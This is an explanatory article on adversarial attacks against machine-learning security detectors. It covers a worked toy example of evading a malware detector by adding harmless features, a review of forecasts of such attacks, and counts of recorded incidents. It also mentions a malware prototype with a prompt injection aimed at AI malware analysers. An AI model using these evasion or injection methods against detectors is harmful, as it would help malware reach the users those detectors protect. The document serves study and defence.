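# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning security defenses: what was forecast and what attackers did

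## How machine-learning detectors work and how they can be attacked

Security software has to decide whether programs, emails, web pages and network traffic are harmful. A machine-learning detector does this with a model, a mathematical function that gives each item a score. The model gets its settings, or parameters, from large numbers of examples that people or other tools have labeled malicious or harmless. Because it generalizes from these examples, it can catch harmful files that nobody has seen before, but it also makes mistakes, which attackers can find or cause in order to get past it. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and of defenses against them.

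### One file's way through a detector

Antivirus vendors keep their products' designs secret, so researchers reconstruct them from what the vendors publish. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built a detector for Windows programs this way and measured every stage of it.

The detector first compares the file with two lists. A blocklist holds signatures, which are byte patterns that analysts have extracted from known malware, and the detector flags any file that matches one. An allowlist holds fingerprints of known harmless programs, such as the files that come with Windows, to prevent false alarms. This takes hundredths of a second. With 236 public signatures, this stage correctly classified about 13 percent of the test files.

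The fake invoice is new, so neither list contains it. The next step is static analysis, which examines a file without running it. Software turns the file into a fixed-length list of numbers called features. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides researchers with a set of 2,568 features. They cover the file's size, the randomness of its bytes (high where content is compressed or encrypted), the results of a search for 76 kinds of text string, the header fields that Windows uses to load the program, and details of the file's digital signature.

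The model turns these numbers into one score, usually between 0 and 1. The detector that Ponte and colleagues built does this with 1,000 small decision trees, each of which adds a little to the total. Whoever runs the detector sets a threshold, and a file that scores above it counts as malicious. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but raises more false alarms. At a threshold of 0.871, the model that accompanied *EMBER* (2018), an earlier release of the same dataset project, caught more than 92.99 percent of the malware and flagged fewer than 0.1 percent of harmless files. At a lower threshold, it caught over 98.2 percent but flagged up to 1 percent of harmless files. On a million harmless files, the first threshold would raise at most 1,000 false alarms and the second at most 10,000.

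Ponte and colleagues also tried two thresholds. In one setting, the detector classified files scoring up to about 0.037 as benign and those scoring about 0.963 or more as malicious. Only the files in between went on to dynamic analysis, in which the detector runs a file in a sandbox, an isolated imitation of a computer, and a second model scores the record of what the file did. Running one file this way took about 8 seconds, compared with a quarter of a second for extracting static features, so there is a strong reason to send few files to the sandbox. Some malware also detects the sandbox and avoids malicious actions until it is outside.

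Human analysts look at a small share of what remains. *FDM* (Vhito, Suaboot and colleagues, 2026), a guide to designing malware detectors, describes how commercial products upload suspicious samples from users' computers to the vendor's cloud. Analysts there confirm new threats, and the vendor sends new signatures and an updated model to every customer. A trick may therefore stop working once the vendor has a few samples of it.

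Many malicious files still get past antivirus products, at least for a while. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 such files that none of the roughly 70 products on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files, flagged at first. When the products scanned the files again at least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products flagged each one.

### Evasion, adversarial examples and poisoning

Evasion is any change to a malicious item that makes a detector miss it. The attacker may guess at the change, make it by hand or compute it. The term "adversarial example" is narrower and means an input that someone has altered, using a search or calculation against a model, so that the model misclassifies it. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the detector's training data, for instance by adding harmful files labeled as harmless, so that the detector later makes mistakes that help the attacker.

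Let *x* be the features of a malicious file, *f(x)* the detector's score for it and *t* the threshold for flagging it. To evade detection, the attacker looks for a small change *d* such that *f(x + d)* falls below *t* and the altered file still works. The size of the change is measured by the burden it puts on the attacker, such as the number of words added to an email. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) instead has the attacker fix the largest change worth making and push the score as low as possible within that limit, because a defender can easily catch a file that scores just under the threshold by lowering the threshold a little.

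### A detector with three features

Take an invented detector that reads three numbers from a file:

- *x₁*, how many system functions the file uses that malware often uses
- *x₂*, the share of its bytes that look random
- *x₃*, how many phrases it contains that are common in harmless software

The detector computes the score *f(x)* = 1.5*x₁* + 2.0*x₂* − 0.4*x₃* and flags any file that scores 4.0 or more. The fake invoice uses three of the suspicious functions, 90 percent of its bytes look random, and it contains two of the harmless phrases. Its score is 4.5 + 1.8 − 0.8 = 5.5, so the detector flags it. To avoid detection, the attacker has to lower the score by more than 1.5.

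The gradient shows which small changes to an input move the score most. In this linear detector it is the list of weights, (1.5, 2.0, −0.4), and it is the same for every file. The share of random-looking bytes has the largest effect per unit of change, and cutting it from 0.9 to 0.1 would lower the score to 3.9. But those bytes are the encrypted part of the malware, and leaving it unencrypted would expose it to the blocklist. Removing two of the suspicious functions would lower the score to 2.5, but the malware would no longer run. Harmless phrases have the smallest weight, but adding them breaks nothing. Adding four lowers the score to 5.5 − 1.6 = 3.9, and the file passes. Adding ten instead lowers it to 1.5, which gives a wider margin.

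Most models used in practice are not linear, so their gradient changes as the file changes. The attacker therefore takes a small step, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Decision trees have no usable gradient because their score changes in jumps. The survey *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) explains that the attacker can instead use more complex searches, or calculate the changes against a smoother substitute model and then use them against the tree-based model.

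The calculations above were done in feature space, on the numbers a model takes as input. The attacker has to send a real file, which is in the problem space. For images the two spaces are nearly the same, because the features are pixels, which anyone can change. But a program's feature extraction can't simply be reversed to turn altered features back into a file. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, list four requirements for a real attack. The attacker must have a way to make the change, the program must still do its job, it must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive automatic clean-up such as the removal of code that never runs.

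Meeting these requirements can push the score back up. Suppose a clean-up step discards phrases that no code uses. The attacker adds code to display the four new phrases, and that code needs one more function from the suspicious group. This raises *x₁* to 4 and the score to 3.9 + 1.5 = 5.4, so the detector catches the file again. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unwanted changes side-effect features. They prove that a working evasive file can exist only if there is a solution in feature space. They also prove that such a solution guarantees a working file if the attacker can turn every permitted change in the features into a real change to the file, a condition that software rarely meets. But their own attack on an Android malware detector met all four requirements and took a few minutes per app on average, so the requirements make attacks harder without ruling them out.

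### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internals, including its features and trained parameters, and can calculate the gradient directly. An attacker with black-box access can only query the model, which means submitting an input and seeing the output. Many cases fall somewhere between. An attacker who lacks the real model can train a surrogate on similar data and craft adversarial examples against it, which may transfer to the real model. Even a black-box attacker needs some knowledge of how the detector works. For example, Biggio and Roli point out that padding a file with code that never runs has no effect on a detector that scores only what a program does when it runs.

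Academic work often assumes that attackers can query a detector and see the results. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) point out that many deployed detectors, including Facebook's spam defenses, give attackers little feedback. An attacker whose message disappears may not learn what removed it, or may learn only much later. Apruzzese and colleagues also object that the terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe only knowledge of the model, which is one component of a larger system that the attacker has to get past.

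Ponte and colleagues computed adversarial versions of malware, partly by inserting pieces of harmless programs, and sent them through the whole pipeline. In the version with a single threshold for the static model, the blocklist, which is the oldest layer and needs the least computing, stopped about 75 percent of the attacks by itself, even when the attacker had an exact copy of the static model. One reason is that the inserted pieces sometimes contained patterns that matched a signature. When the attacker also knew the signatures and avoided them, the share fell to about 25 percent. These figures come from a research system with public signatures, and the researchers expect that an attack aimed at the whole pipeline at once would do at least as well as theirs.

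### From spam to images

Spammers were evading learned filters before there was much theory about evasion. They misspelled words that filters associated with spam and added words typical of ordinary mail. According to Biggio and Roli, spammers began putting the whole message inside an image around 2005. When filters started extracting text from images, spammers added random noise to the images.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how well the added words worked. They trained two common kinds of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled. Like the toy detector above, both filters add up the weights of the words in a message and compare the sum with a threshold. The table shows how many words an attacker had to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

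| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Educated guess, no queries | 112 words | 149 words |
| First good words found by querying | 59 words (3,083 queries) | 20 words (4,262 queries) |
| Best words found by querying | 29 words (61,982 queries) | 9 words (68,987 queries) |

The guesses in the first row came from comparing word frequencies in public collections of English with those in spam. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers had already used so many of them. The attacks in the lower rows are early black-box adversarial examples, and whether they are worthwhile depends on the target. Lowd and Meek estimated that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to get 10 million emails delivered, while 10,000 might be too many against a filter that guards 1,000 accounts. Retraining the filters on the altered spam restored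 roughly their original accuracy, and it was the only remedy they found effective. Their companion paper, *Adversarial Learning* (2005), describes how an attacker could learn enough about a linear filter to evade it, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker knows the filter perfectly.

For some years researchers hoped that nonlinear models would be harder to evade. Biggio and Roli recall a 2013 test of one such model, a detector of malicious PDF files, in which the most aggressive evasion its makers could think of worked for only 0.025 percent of the malicious samples. But that attack was better suited to linear models. In the same year Biggio, Corona and colleagues used the gradient to attack PDF detectors that counted about 100 keywords describing a document's structure. Since removing an object tends to corrupt a PDF, they allowed the attack only to add keywords. With the threshold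 set for 0.5 percent false alarms, 5 to 10 additions were enough to evade the linear detector almost every time. Neural networks were harder to evade at first because their score is nearly flat far from the threshold, so the gradient gives no direction to follow. Adding a term to the attack that pulled the file toward known harmless ones largely solved this problem. Attacks computed on a surrogate model trained on only 100 samples worked almost as well as attacks computed on the real one. The experiment changed the keyword counts rather than actual PDFs, because the researchers argued that adding the matching keywords to a real file is straightforward.

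Work on images made the field popular. Christian Szegedy and colleagues were trying to find out what image-recognition networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify a photograph. They expected visible changes to the object or its background, but the changes were almost imperceptible. Biggio and Roli date the surge of interest from 2014 and counted more than 150 papers in the two years before their survey. They also think the image work led researchers to the misleading assumption that an adversarial example should be as close as possible to the original. That makes sense for studying how stable a network is, but a malware author doesn't need to stay close to the original and can add a great deal to a file, as long as it still runs and evades detection.

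Attackers have evaded filters by hand, with tricks such as misspelled words and noisy images, for as long as filters have existed. The forecasts that followed the image research were about computed adversarial examples. The two are hard to tell apart afterwards, since a blurred logo on a fake login page might come from an optimization algorithm or from someone trying things until one worked. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker.

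## What was forecast between 2016 and 2021

A forecast of computed attacks is hard to check if nobody can tell afterwards whether an attacker computed a change or found it by chance. Several forecasters in these years made checking harder by giving no date or not saying what they would count. Many of the warnings were claims about what attackers could do, not forecasts of what they would do. "Attackers can poison a detector's training data" is true once a researcher has done it in a laboratory, even if no criminal ever tries. A forecast that attackers will do it by a certain year, or in a certain share of cases, can turn out to be wrong.

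The phrase "AI attack" also caused confusion, because people used it both for attacks on a defender's model and for attacks in which criminals use machine learning as a tool, for example to write phishing emails. Security researchers at IBM predicted, under the heading "AI versus AI", that in 2018 criminals would begin using machine learning to imitate human behavior, which they could do without attacking a detector.

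### McAfee's arms race

In November 2017 the security company McAfee released its *McAfee Labs 2018 Threats Predictions Report*, which collected the views of its researchers and technology executives. They listed machine learning first and predicted an "arms race" over the following year. They expected attackers to use machine learning more and to "expand their efforts to discover and disrupt" defenders' models. They also expected researchers to analyze an attack during the year and show that it was "driven by some form of machine learning". The technology news site Datanami (2017) repeated the prediction, specifying 2018.

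McAfee's staff also expected attackers to study models as they had long studied malware signatures, looking for ways around them. Attackers would probe a model from outside, read published research or recruit an insider. Once they had a reasonable copy of the model, they would work out how to evade it or poison it, perhaps until it blocked everything and was useless to the customer. McAfee was firmer in the press release than in the report, saying that adversaries would "certainly" employ machine learning and would seek to disrupt detection models.

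One published analysis of a single attack in 2018 would have fulfilled the dated prediction. The attack need not have touched a detector, since machine learning also "drives" a phishing campaign if a model writes the emails. Only the prediction about disrupting defenders' models concerned detectors, and McAfee gave no figure for such efforts in 2017, so nobody could have shown in 2018 whether they had grown.

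### From attack papers to a prediction

In February 2018, 26 researchers from universities, policy institutes, AI companies and the security firm Endgame published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), which grew out of a workshop in Oxford a year earlier. They expected attacks exploiting the vulnerabilities of AI systems, mainly to adversarial examples and data poisoning, to "become more typical" unless defenders developed adequate defenses. They reasoned that nobody had fixed these vulnerabilities and that AI systems would probably soon be everywhere. They gave no deadline, but they considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, which points to early 2023.

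This argument goes from the opportunity to use adversarial examples straight to their use, without addressing whether attackers would find them easier or more reliable than their existing methods.

Read strictly, "more typical" would come true only if these attacks made up a growing share of real ones. On a loose reading, a handful of cases would be enough, because the starting point was so low. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack by criminals or states, and added that investigators might have trouble telling AI from human labor or simple automation. They did cite a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, but it also concerned AI as a tool, with 62 percent of respondents expecting attackers to use it within 12 months.

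Brundage and colleagues had research to draw on rather than incidents. Hyrum Anderson of Endgame, one of the 26 co-authors, had worked with others to build a program that learned by trial and error to alter Windows malware until it got past a machine-learning detector. Another group had made malicious PDF files that evaded PDF detectors. Brundage and colleagues expected "similar efforts by cybercriminals and state actors" as the techniques spread. They suggested that an attacker could use VirusTotal by uploading many variants of a program and keeping whichever one the fewest products flagged. Four years later, Anderson co-wrote a paper with Apruzzese and others saying that real attackers don't compute gradients.

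Researchers who published attack and defense papers usually made weaker predictions. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the field as fueled by "what ifs", since no one can rule out that a powerful adversary will some day attack the models inside real systems. That possibility is a reason to study an attack, but no event could refute it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked at well over fifty papers on defending models against small changes to their inputs. The papers gave security as their motive but seldom included a real-world example, and almost never discussed one at length. Malware detection was one of the examples they mentioned.

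Some journalists made bolder forecasts. James Kobielus wrote in *Anti-adversarial machine learning defences start to take root* (TechCentral.ie, 2020) that general knowledge of these attacks would "almost certainly" lead terrorists, criminals or mischief-makers to exploit them. He set no date and acknowledged that the research literature consisted of simulated attacks in laboratories.

### Gartner's 30 percent

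The number that people kept repeating came from Gartner, a research and advisory firm. On October 21, 2019, Gartner (2019) announced ten strategic technology trends for 2020, including "AI security". The press release has no figure for attacks, but the e-book *Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2020* (2020) predicts that in 30 percent of "all AI cyberattacks" up to the end of 2022, attackers will use one of three methods against systems that run on AI: poisoning the training data, stealing the model or feeding it adversarial samples. Microsoft's blog post *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) repeats the prediction in the same words and dates it to October 2019.

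Gartner gave both a share and a deadline, which most forecasters did not, but it left "AI cyberattacks" undefined. A box just above the prediction in the e-book describes how attackers use AI, and its example is a phishing email in the style of the victim's mother. If the term means attacks of that kind, Gartner predicted that 30 percent of attacks made with AI would also be aimed at AI. If it means attacks on AI systems, Gartner predicted that 30 percent would use the three methods and the rest would use something more ordinary, such as a flaw in the surrounding software.

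Either way, checking the forecast would require a count of AI cyberattacks up to the end of 2022, and the e-book contains no such count for any year. If there had been only ten in the period, three would have been enough to fulfill the prediction. All three could have been model thefts or attacks on chatbots or driverless cars, with none on malware detectors.

Writers who repeated the prediction often changed it. Kobielus wrote "cyberattacks on AI apps", which adopts one reading of the ambiguous original without noting the ambiguity. Hiter's *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning?* (2021) said the prediction covered "all cyberattacks". In December 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues made much the same change inside quotation marks and dated the prediction to 2020. VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising* gives the right denominator but omits the deadline, so a prediction about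 the years up to 2022 reads like one about the future in general.

| Version | 30 percent of what | Methods | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | all AI cyberattacks | poisoning, model theft, adversarial samples | through 2022 |
| TechCentral.ie | all cyberattacks on AI apps | "adversarial tactics" | two years from late 2019 |
| Hiter | all cyberattacks | data poisoning or another adversarial method | by 2022 |
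| Apruzzese and colleagues | cyberattacks | poisoning, model theft, adversarial examples | by 2022 |
| VentureBeat | all AI cyberattacks | poisoning, model theft, adversarial samples | none |

Leaving out the word "AI" turns Gartner's forecast about 30% of AI cyberattacks into one about 30% of all cyberattacks. If, hypothetically, 1,000 of a year's million cyberattacks were AI cyberattacks, the original forecast would be 300 attacks using the three methods, and the misquoted one would be 300,000. The rarer AI cyberattacks are, the larger the error. Because the three methods work only on systems that contain a model, the misquotation also implies that at least three in ten cyberattacks would target such systems. That was implausible in 2019, when attackers commonly relied on stolen passwords and ordinary ransomware.

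Hiter's article contains the misquotation, and a few paragraphs later it says that only "a small handful" of adversarial attacks had succeeded in the real world. Its best-known example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse in 2016 by sending it abuse. The error weakened the argument of Apruzzese and colleagues, who cited the prediction as one of the warnings that practitioners had surprisingly ignored. Ignoring a forecast about 30 percent of a small and undefined category is less surprising than ignoring one about 30 percent of all cyberattacks.

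Gartner's later advice was vaguer. In *How to Make AI Trustworthy*, published in June 2021, Moore (2021) listed poisoned data, model theft and queries used to work out a model's logic as new threats to companies using AI. Moore wrote that these "can" or "could" occur, but gave no percentage or year for any of them.

### "The threat is not hypothetical"

Microsoft's October 2020 post announced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of ways to attack machine-learning systems that Microsoft compiled with the nonprofit MITRE and 11 other organizations. In the post, Microsoft reported a "notable increase" in attacks on commercial machine-learning systems over four years, without giving numbers. As support, it cited the first entry, in 2020, for a machine-learning component of a commercial system in the public list of software vulnerabilities. It also cited a warning from the CERT center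 at Carnegie Mellon University that attackers could make many current systems misclassify inputs. Both are evidence of weaknesses, but neither is a record of a criminal using one.

Months later, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defense, cited the post as evidence in its 2021 final report. In the first chapter, *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, the commissioners listed five threats that "already have been, or soon will be, developed and used" against the United States. The fourth was "adversarial AI", by which they meant manipulating, evading, poisoning, stealing and biasing AI systems. They wrote, "The threat is not hypothetical: adversarial attacks are happening", and said commercial systems were already affected.

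The footnote to that sentence cites only the Microsoft post, which presents Gartner's prediction as a reason to take the threat seriously. NSCAI's statement about the present therefore rested partly on a forecast. For an earlier statement that companies and researchers had documented such attacks, NSCAI cited the case studies in the threat matrix. It also reported that only three of 28 organizations had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, a figure from Microsoft's survey.

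The commission's forecast is worded so loosely that it could almost never be proved wrong. "Soon" has no date, and "already have been, or soon will be" covers both a threat that has arrived and one that hasn't. The list of methods is broad enough to include spammers' old tricks against learned filters. The commissioners didn't make a narrower claim that would have been worth testing, such as that hostile states or criminals would use computed adversarial examples or poisoned training data against American security systems within some number of years. They did recommend that agencies set up teams to attack the government's own AI systems, which would make sense even if hostile attacks were still some way off.

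### The doubters

Some of the sharpest doubts came from people who worked on adversarial examples. Gilmer's co-authors included Ian Goodfellow, who had worked with Szegedy on the original image results. In July 2018 they compared the rules that most papers assumed with what real attackers would want to do. Under those rules the attacker receives a random input, such as a photograph, and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product or service where an attacker would need the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original, and couldn't find a compelling one.

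Gilmer and colleagues went through the usual examples of adversarial attacks. In papers about self-driving cars, attackers placed carefully computed patterns on a stop sign, although knocking the sign over takes no expertise and works every time. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing do have to evade automatic copyright checks, but they crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate the result. Gilmer and colleagues also shared Biggio and Roli's objection about malware, finding it "implausible" that malware writers would limit themselves to small changes. Sophisticated ones already encrypted a program's contents and varied the decryption code from copy to copy.

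Gilmer and colleagues doubted that attackers would use the methods in the papers, but they did not predict that attackers would leave detectors alone. They called spam and malware real contests between attackers and learned models, and exempted earlier research on them from their criticism. They also assumed that companies expected a motivated attacker to be able to fool their learned malware detectors, and often deployed them against unsophisticated opponents with little reason to try. McAfee had expected criminals to copy a detector's model and develop attacks against the copy, while Gilmer and colleagues expected them to think about a detector's features only when it helped. The two views differ on how much effort the attack takes, which Brundage and colleagues had left out of their inference.

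Two years later, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), mainly from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, reached a similar view in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*. They tested deployed systems with millions of users and had full access to the software and models. They concluded that the adversarial examples researchers most often study are "not a significant concern for real-world deployments", and that much less sophisticated attacks were more probable and just as hard to stop. Many of the weaknesses they found were in the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models. Even with full access, their attacks seldom succeeded on the first try, so a system that stopped answering after a few bad inputs would make an attack harder. The paper gives few details of the products, and its examples come largely from computer vision, so it is weaker evidence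 about malware or phishing detectors than about machine learning in general.

That paper appeared in July 2020, three months before another part of the same company announced that attacks were on the rise. When Microsoft surveyed 28 businesses, security analysts also generally regarded attacks on machine-learning systems as a futuristic concern, an attitude the October post called "marked cognitive dissonance". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade such a detector.

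## How many such attacks have been recorded

Nobody has a full count of attacks on machine-learning detectors. Partial counts come from a search of an incident database, a catalogue of case studies, an academic review of supposedly real-world attacks, and surveys of people who build or protect machine-learning systems. All of them suggest a small number, but they measure different things, and some hardly concern detectors.

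### Databases and catalogues

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that failed or caused harm. Of its more than 1,600 reports, two matched the keyword "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning", so at most half a percent matched either term.

This is weak evidence about how often attacks happen. Neither search would find an article saying that criminals had "fooled" a spam filter, and an article could match while mentioning the term only in passing. Malicious files that get past antivirus products also rarely make the news. But the results do show that, a few months before Gartner's deadline, there was very little public reporting of the kind of attack forecast.

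The threat matrix that Microsoft announced with MITRE in 2020 grew into a larger catalogue called ATLAS. Its case studies are easier to interpret because MITRE labels each one an "incident" or an "exercise". Of the first 64 case studies in its July release, MITRE ATLAS's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026), 18 are incidents and 46 are exercises, mostly tests by academics, security firms or a company's own staff. An incident need not involve a hostile attacker. In one, researchers at the firm spiderSilk found that anyone could register for access to the source code of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company.

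| What happened | Incidents | Involving security detectors or their data |
|---|---|---|
| Someone altered or faked images to get past a learned model | 4 | 1 |
| Someone wrote text to mislead language models that analyze malware | 1 | 1 |
| Someone flooded a system with abusive or altered data | 2 | 1 |
| Someone exploited ordinary software, accounts or downloads around an AI system | 8 | 0 |
| Companies queried a model at scale to copy its abilities | 1 | 0 |
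| Malware used an online AI service while running | 2 | 0 |

The largest group is ordinary computer crime, such as stolen cloud passwords and malicious software packages, in which the victim happened to be running AI.

Eight of the 64 case studies concern security detectors or the data that feeds them, and five of those are exercises. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks attacked two detectors of malware's network activity, Kaspersky's researchers attacked one of the company's own malware models, and outside researchers got past products from Cylance and Proofpoint. The other three are incidents, and none includes evidence that the attacker computed an adversarial example. In one, phishing pages carried altered brand logos. MITRE calls these pages "adversarial examples" but describes the changes as manual. In another, an unidentified person sent many automatically rewritten copies of one ransomware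 program to VirusTotal, for unknown reasons. The third is a malware prototype from 2025 containing a prompt injection, which is text meant to make a language model that reads the file treat it as an instruction. The injection failed on the models that the security firm Check Point tried.

Criminals got past learned models outside computer security, sometimes by very simple means. One man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California and collected at least $3.4 million. He used forged driver's licenses with photographs of himself in wigs. The identity-checking company ID.me compared each license with a selfie, so he wore the same wig in the selfie.

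MITRE's grades for attack techniques show the same difference between evasion and computed attacks. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a realistic test, and "realized" if a hostile actor has used it in a real incident. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS records, lists the broad technique of evading an AI model, which includes deepfakes, as "realized". Under *Adversarial AI Attacks*, it lists developing one's own adversarial attack as only "demonstrated".

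ATLAS grew from 33 case studies in September 2025 to at least 65 in July 2026, but little of that growth comes from attacks on detectors. MITRE has added 42 of the first 64 case studies since March 2025, and most of the new ones involve chatbots and AI agents. Only two of the 42 concern security detectors: the malware prototype and the 2022 phishing pages. MITRE's *secure ai v2 release* (2026) has a similar emphasis. Its first scenarios for simulating attacks include prompt injection against organizations' chatbots.

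The catalogue can't supply a rate either, because MITRE and its contributors choose instructive cases and never hear of many attacks. Whether its incidents fit Gartner's forecast depends on definitions. Of the six from 2020 to 2022, four used the methods Gartner named, far more than 30 percent, if "adversarial samples" include altered logos, wigs and faked faces and the VirusTotal uploads count as poisoning, but none did if only computed adversarial examples and proven poisoning count.

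### Eight cases under review

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, by Raff, Benaroch and Farris (first circulated in 2023, published in 2025), examined cases that others had presented as real. They started with the ATLAS case studies and dropped any that lacked a detailed outside reference or relied only on human effort, such as the corruption of the chatbot Tay. They then added well-known papers that claimed to show practical attacks, for a total of eight cases.

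For a case to count as real-world, they required that it happen outside academia, to an organization that did not want it, and that the attacker mean harm. They listed six reasons why a case might fall short:

1. The attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal.
2. The attack would not achieve what a real attacker wants.
3. The defender could largely prevent it with existing tools from outside machine learning.
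4. It took place in a purely academic setting with prepared data.
5. Academics imitated a real attack, perhaps on a live product, but without malice.
6. Outsiders found the weakness and told the victim, who acted on it, and no one has confirmed criminal use.

| Case | Who did it | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text added to malware to pass Cylance's detector | Security researchers | 6 |
| Emails written to pass Proofpoint's spam filter | Security researchers | 2, 6 |
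| Clearview AI's exposed code and data | Security researchers | 6 |
| Copying a translation service | Academics | 2, 4, 5 |
| A printed patch on a hat to defeat face recognition | Academics | 1, 2, 4 |
| A sound that fools a voice-identity check | Academics | 2, 3, 4 |
| Faked faces at a Chinese government tax office | Criminals | 3 |
| Copying Google's search results | Microsoft, according to Google | None |

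Only the tax-office case involved criminals. They used stolen photographs and deepfakes to impersonate people to a face-recognition system and obtained $77 million with false invoices. Google's accusation was against a competitor, Microsoft, which denied it. In both cases involving security detectors, researchers carried out the attack and reported what they had found.

The selection rules explain part of this result. Raff and colleagues removed attacks that relied on human effort alone, which are the kind criminals most often carry out, and the attacks they added came from research papers. Their results therefore show that algorithmic attacks by criminals are hard to find, but not how common evasion is in general. They also searched for poisoning by attackers who lacked full knowledge of the target and found no examples.

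Whether a defense is worth having depends on how common attacks are, because a robust model, meaning one trained to resist adversarial examples, usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. If the ordinary model's accuracy on those inputs is *A*, the robust model's is *A* − *z*, and a share *p* of all inputs is adversarial. This comparison assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs, and that all mistakes are equally harmful. The ordinary model's error rate is then (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *p*, and the robust model's is 1 − *A* + *z*. The two are equal when *z* = *Ap*.

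If *A* is 95 percent and one input in a hundred is an attack, the robust model breaks even at 94.05 percent accuracy. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, it can give up less than a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy. Attacks that do far more damage than ordinary mistakes would justify a larger sacrifice, and Raff and colleagues advise governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models to take the risk seriously. A company needs at least a rough estimate of *p* to do this calculation, and the case studies don't provide one.

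### What practitioners reported

Most surveys of people who work with machine learning ask what they think about attacks or how they prepare for them. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues published Microsoft's survey of 28 organizations in 11 industries. According to Apruzzese and colleagues' summary, most participants didn't know how to respond to adversarial machine learning. They worried most about poisoning, and Raff and colleagues later had more trouble finding an example of it than of any other attack. Only six of the 28 organizations were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

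Later studies found a similar lack of preparation. In 2021, Boenisch and colleagues reported that many developers admitted they had never thought about securing their models. Sun and colleagues examined mobile apps containing machine-learning models that year and found that 41 percent did nothing to protect the models. Bieringer and colleagues interviewed developers in 2022 and concluded that most didn't understand the subject well enough to secure a system in use, although a third felt insecure about it. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners the same year, who generally responded "Why do so?" to the idea of defending against these attacks.

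In 2023, Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers, who had little encouragement from their employers to address adversarial attacks and could not judge how large the risk was. In 2024, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners to compare the assumptions in attack research with how companies use AI. They found that researchers often assume attackers have information that real attackers would seldom have.

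None of this establishes how many attacks took place. People who have never considered an attack are unlikely to notice one, so they would probably be just as indifferent if attacks were happening. Security companies are better placed to know, since part of their business is finding out what their detectors missed. In July 2022, an employee of the antivirus company Sophos wrote on Twitter that "Adversarial examples are not the primary concern at Sophos." Konstantin Berlin, the company's head of AI, asked why anyone would prioritize them when so many more common attacks already got past detection. He was describing only one company's priorities, but he was in a position to see which attacks got through.

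Gartner's 2025 survey of 302 security leaders asked about attacks that had already happened, and 32 percent reported attacks on AI applications through their prompts. This does not fulfill the company's earlier forecast of 30 percent, because the survey measured a share of organizations and the forecast was about a share of attacks. The survey figure also covers only attacks on programs that follow written instructions, such as chatbots and assistants, and not attacks on malware, phishing or intrusion detectors.

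### Could the attacks be invisible?

A low count could also mean that the attacks happen and nobody sees them. A detector that misses a malicious file raises no alarm, and the victim may never learn of the break-in or may prefer to keep quiet. Even if the file turns up later, nobody can prove how its author made it, though Apruzzese and colleagues think forensic methods might one day help. Until then, a confirmed count of zero is to be expected even if some computed attacks have taken place.

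The claim that successful evasion stays hidden is weaker, because security companies regularly discover their own misses, as with the initially undetected files that Joyce and colleagues collected. Some phishing detectors send doubtful pages to human analysts, which is how the altered logos were found. A company can also check a random sample of everything its detector has processed, as Raff and colleagues recommend. If careful analysis of 3,000 randomly chosen items finds no missed attacks, the true rate of misses is probably below 0.1 percent, because a rate that high would produce at least one miss in about 95 percent of such samples. But a detector that handles a million items a day could still miss up to 1,000 attacks a day. Random checks can rule out a high rate of missed attacks, but they would almost certainly overlook a single careful intruder.

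Victims' silence matters less here than for ordinary break-ins, because others do most of the reporting. Security firms and research teams reported ten of the 18 incidents in MITRE ATLAS, and companies whose own products or services were attacked reported six. Security firms gain attention from being first to describe a new technique. Check Point published its finding about the malware prototype even though the planted text didn't work and the malware was unfinished. MITRE listed the VirusTotal uploads without knowing who was responsible or why, so a suspicious case can be listed without proof of the attacker's methods. But a vendor whose own detector has failed may well fix it quietly, and a customer would have no way of knowing.

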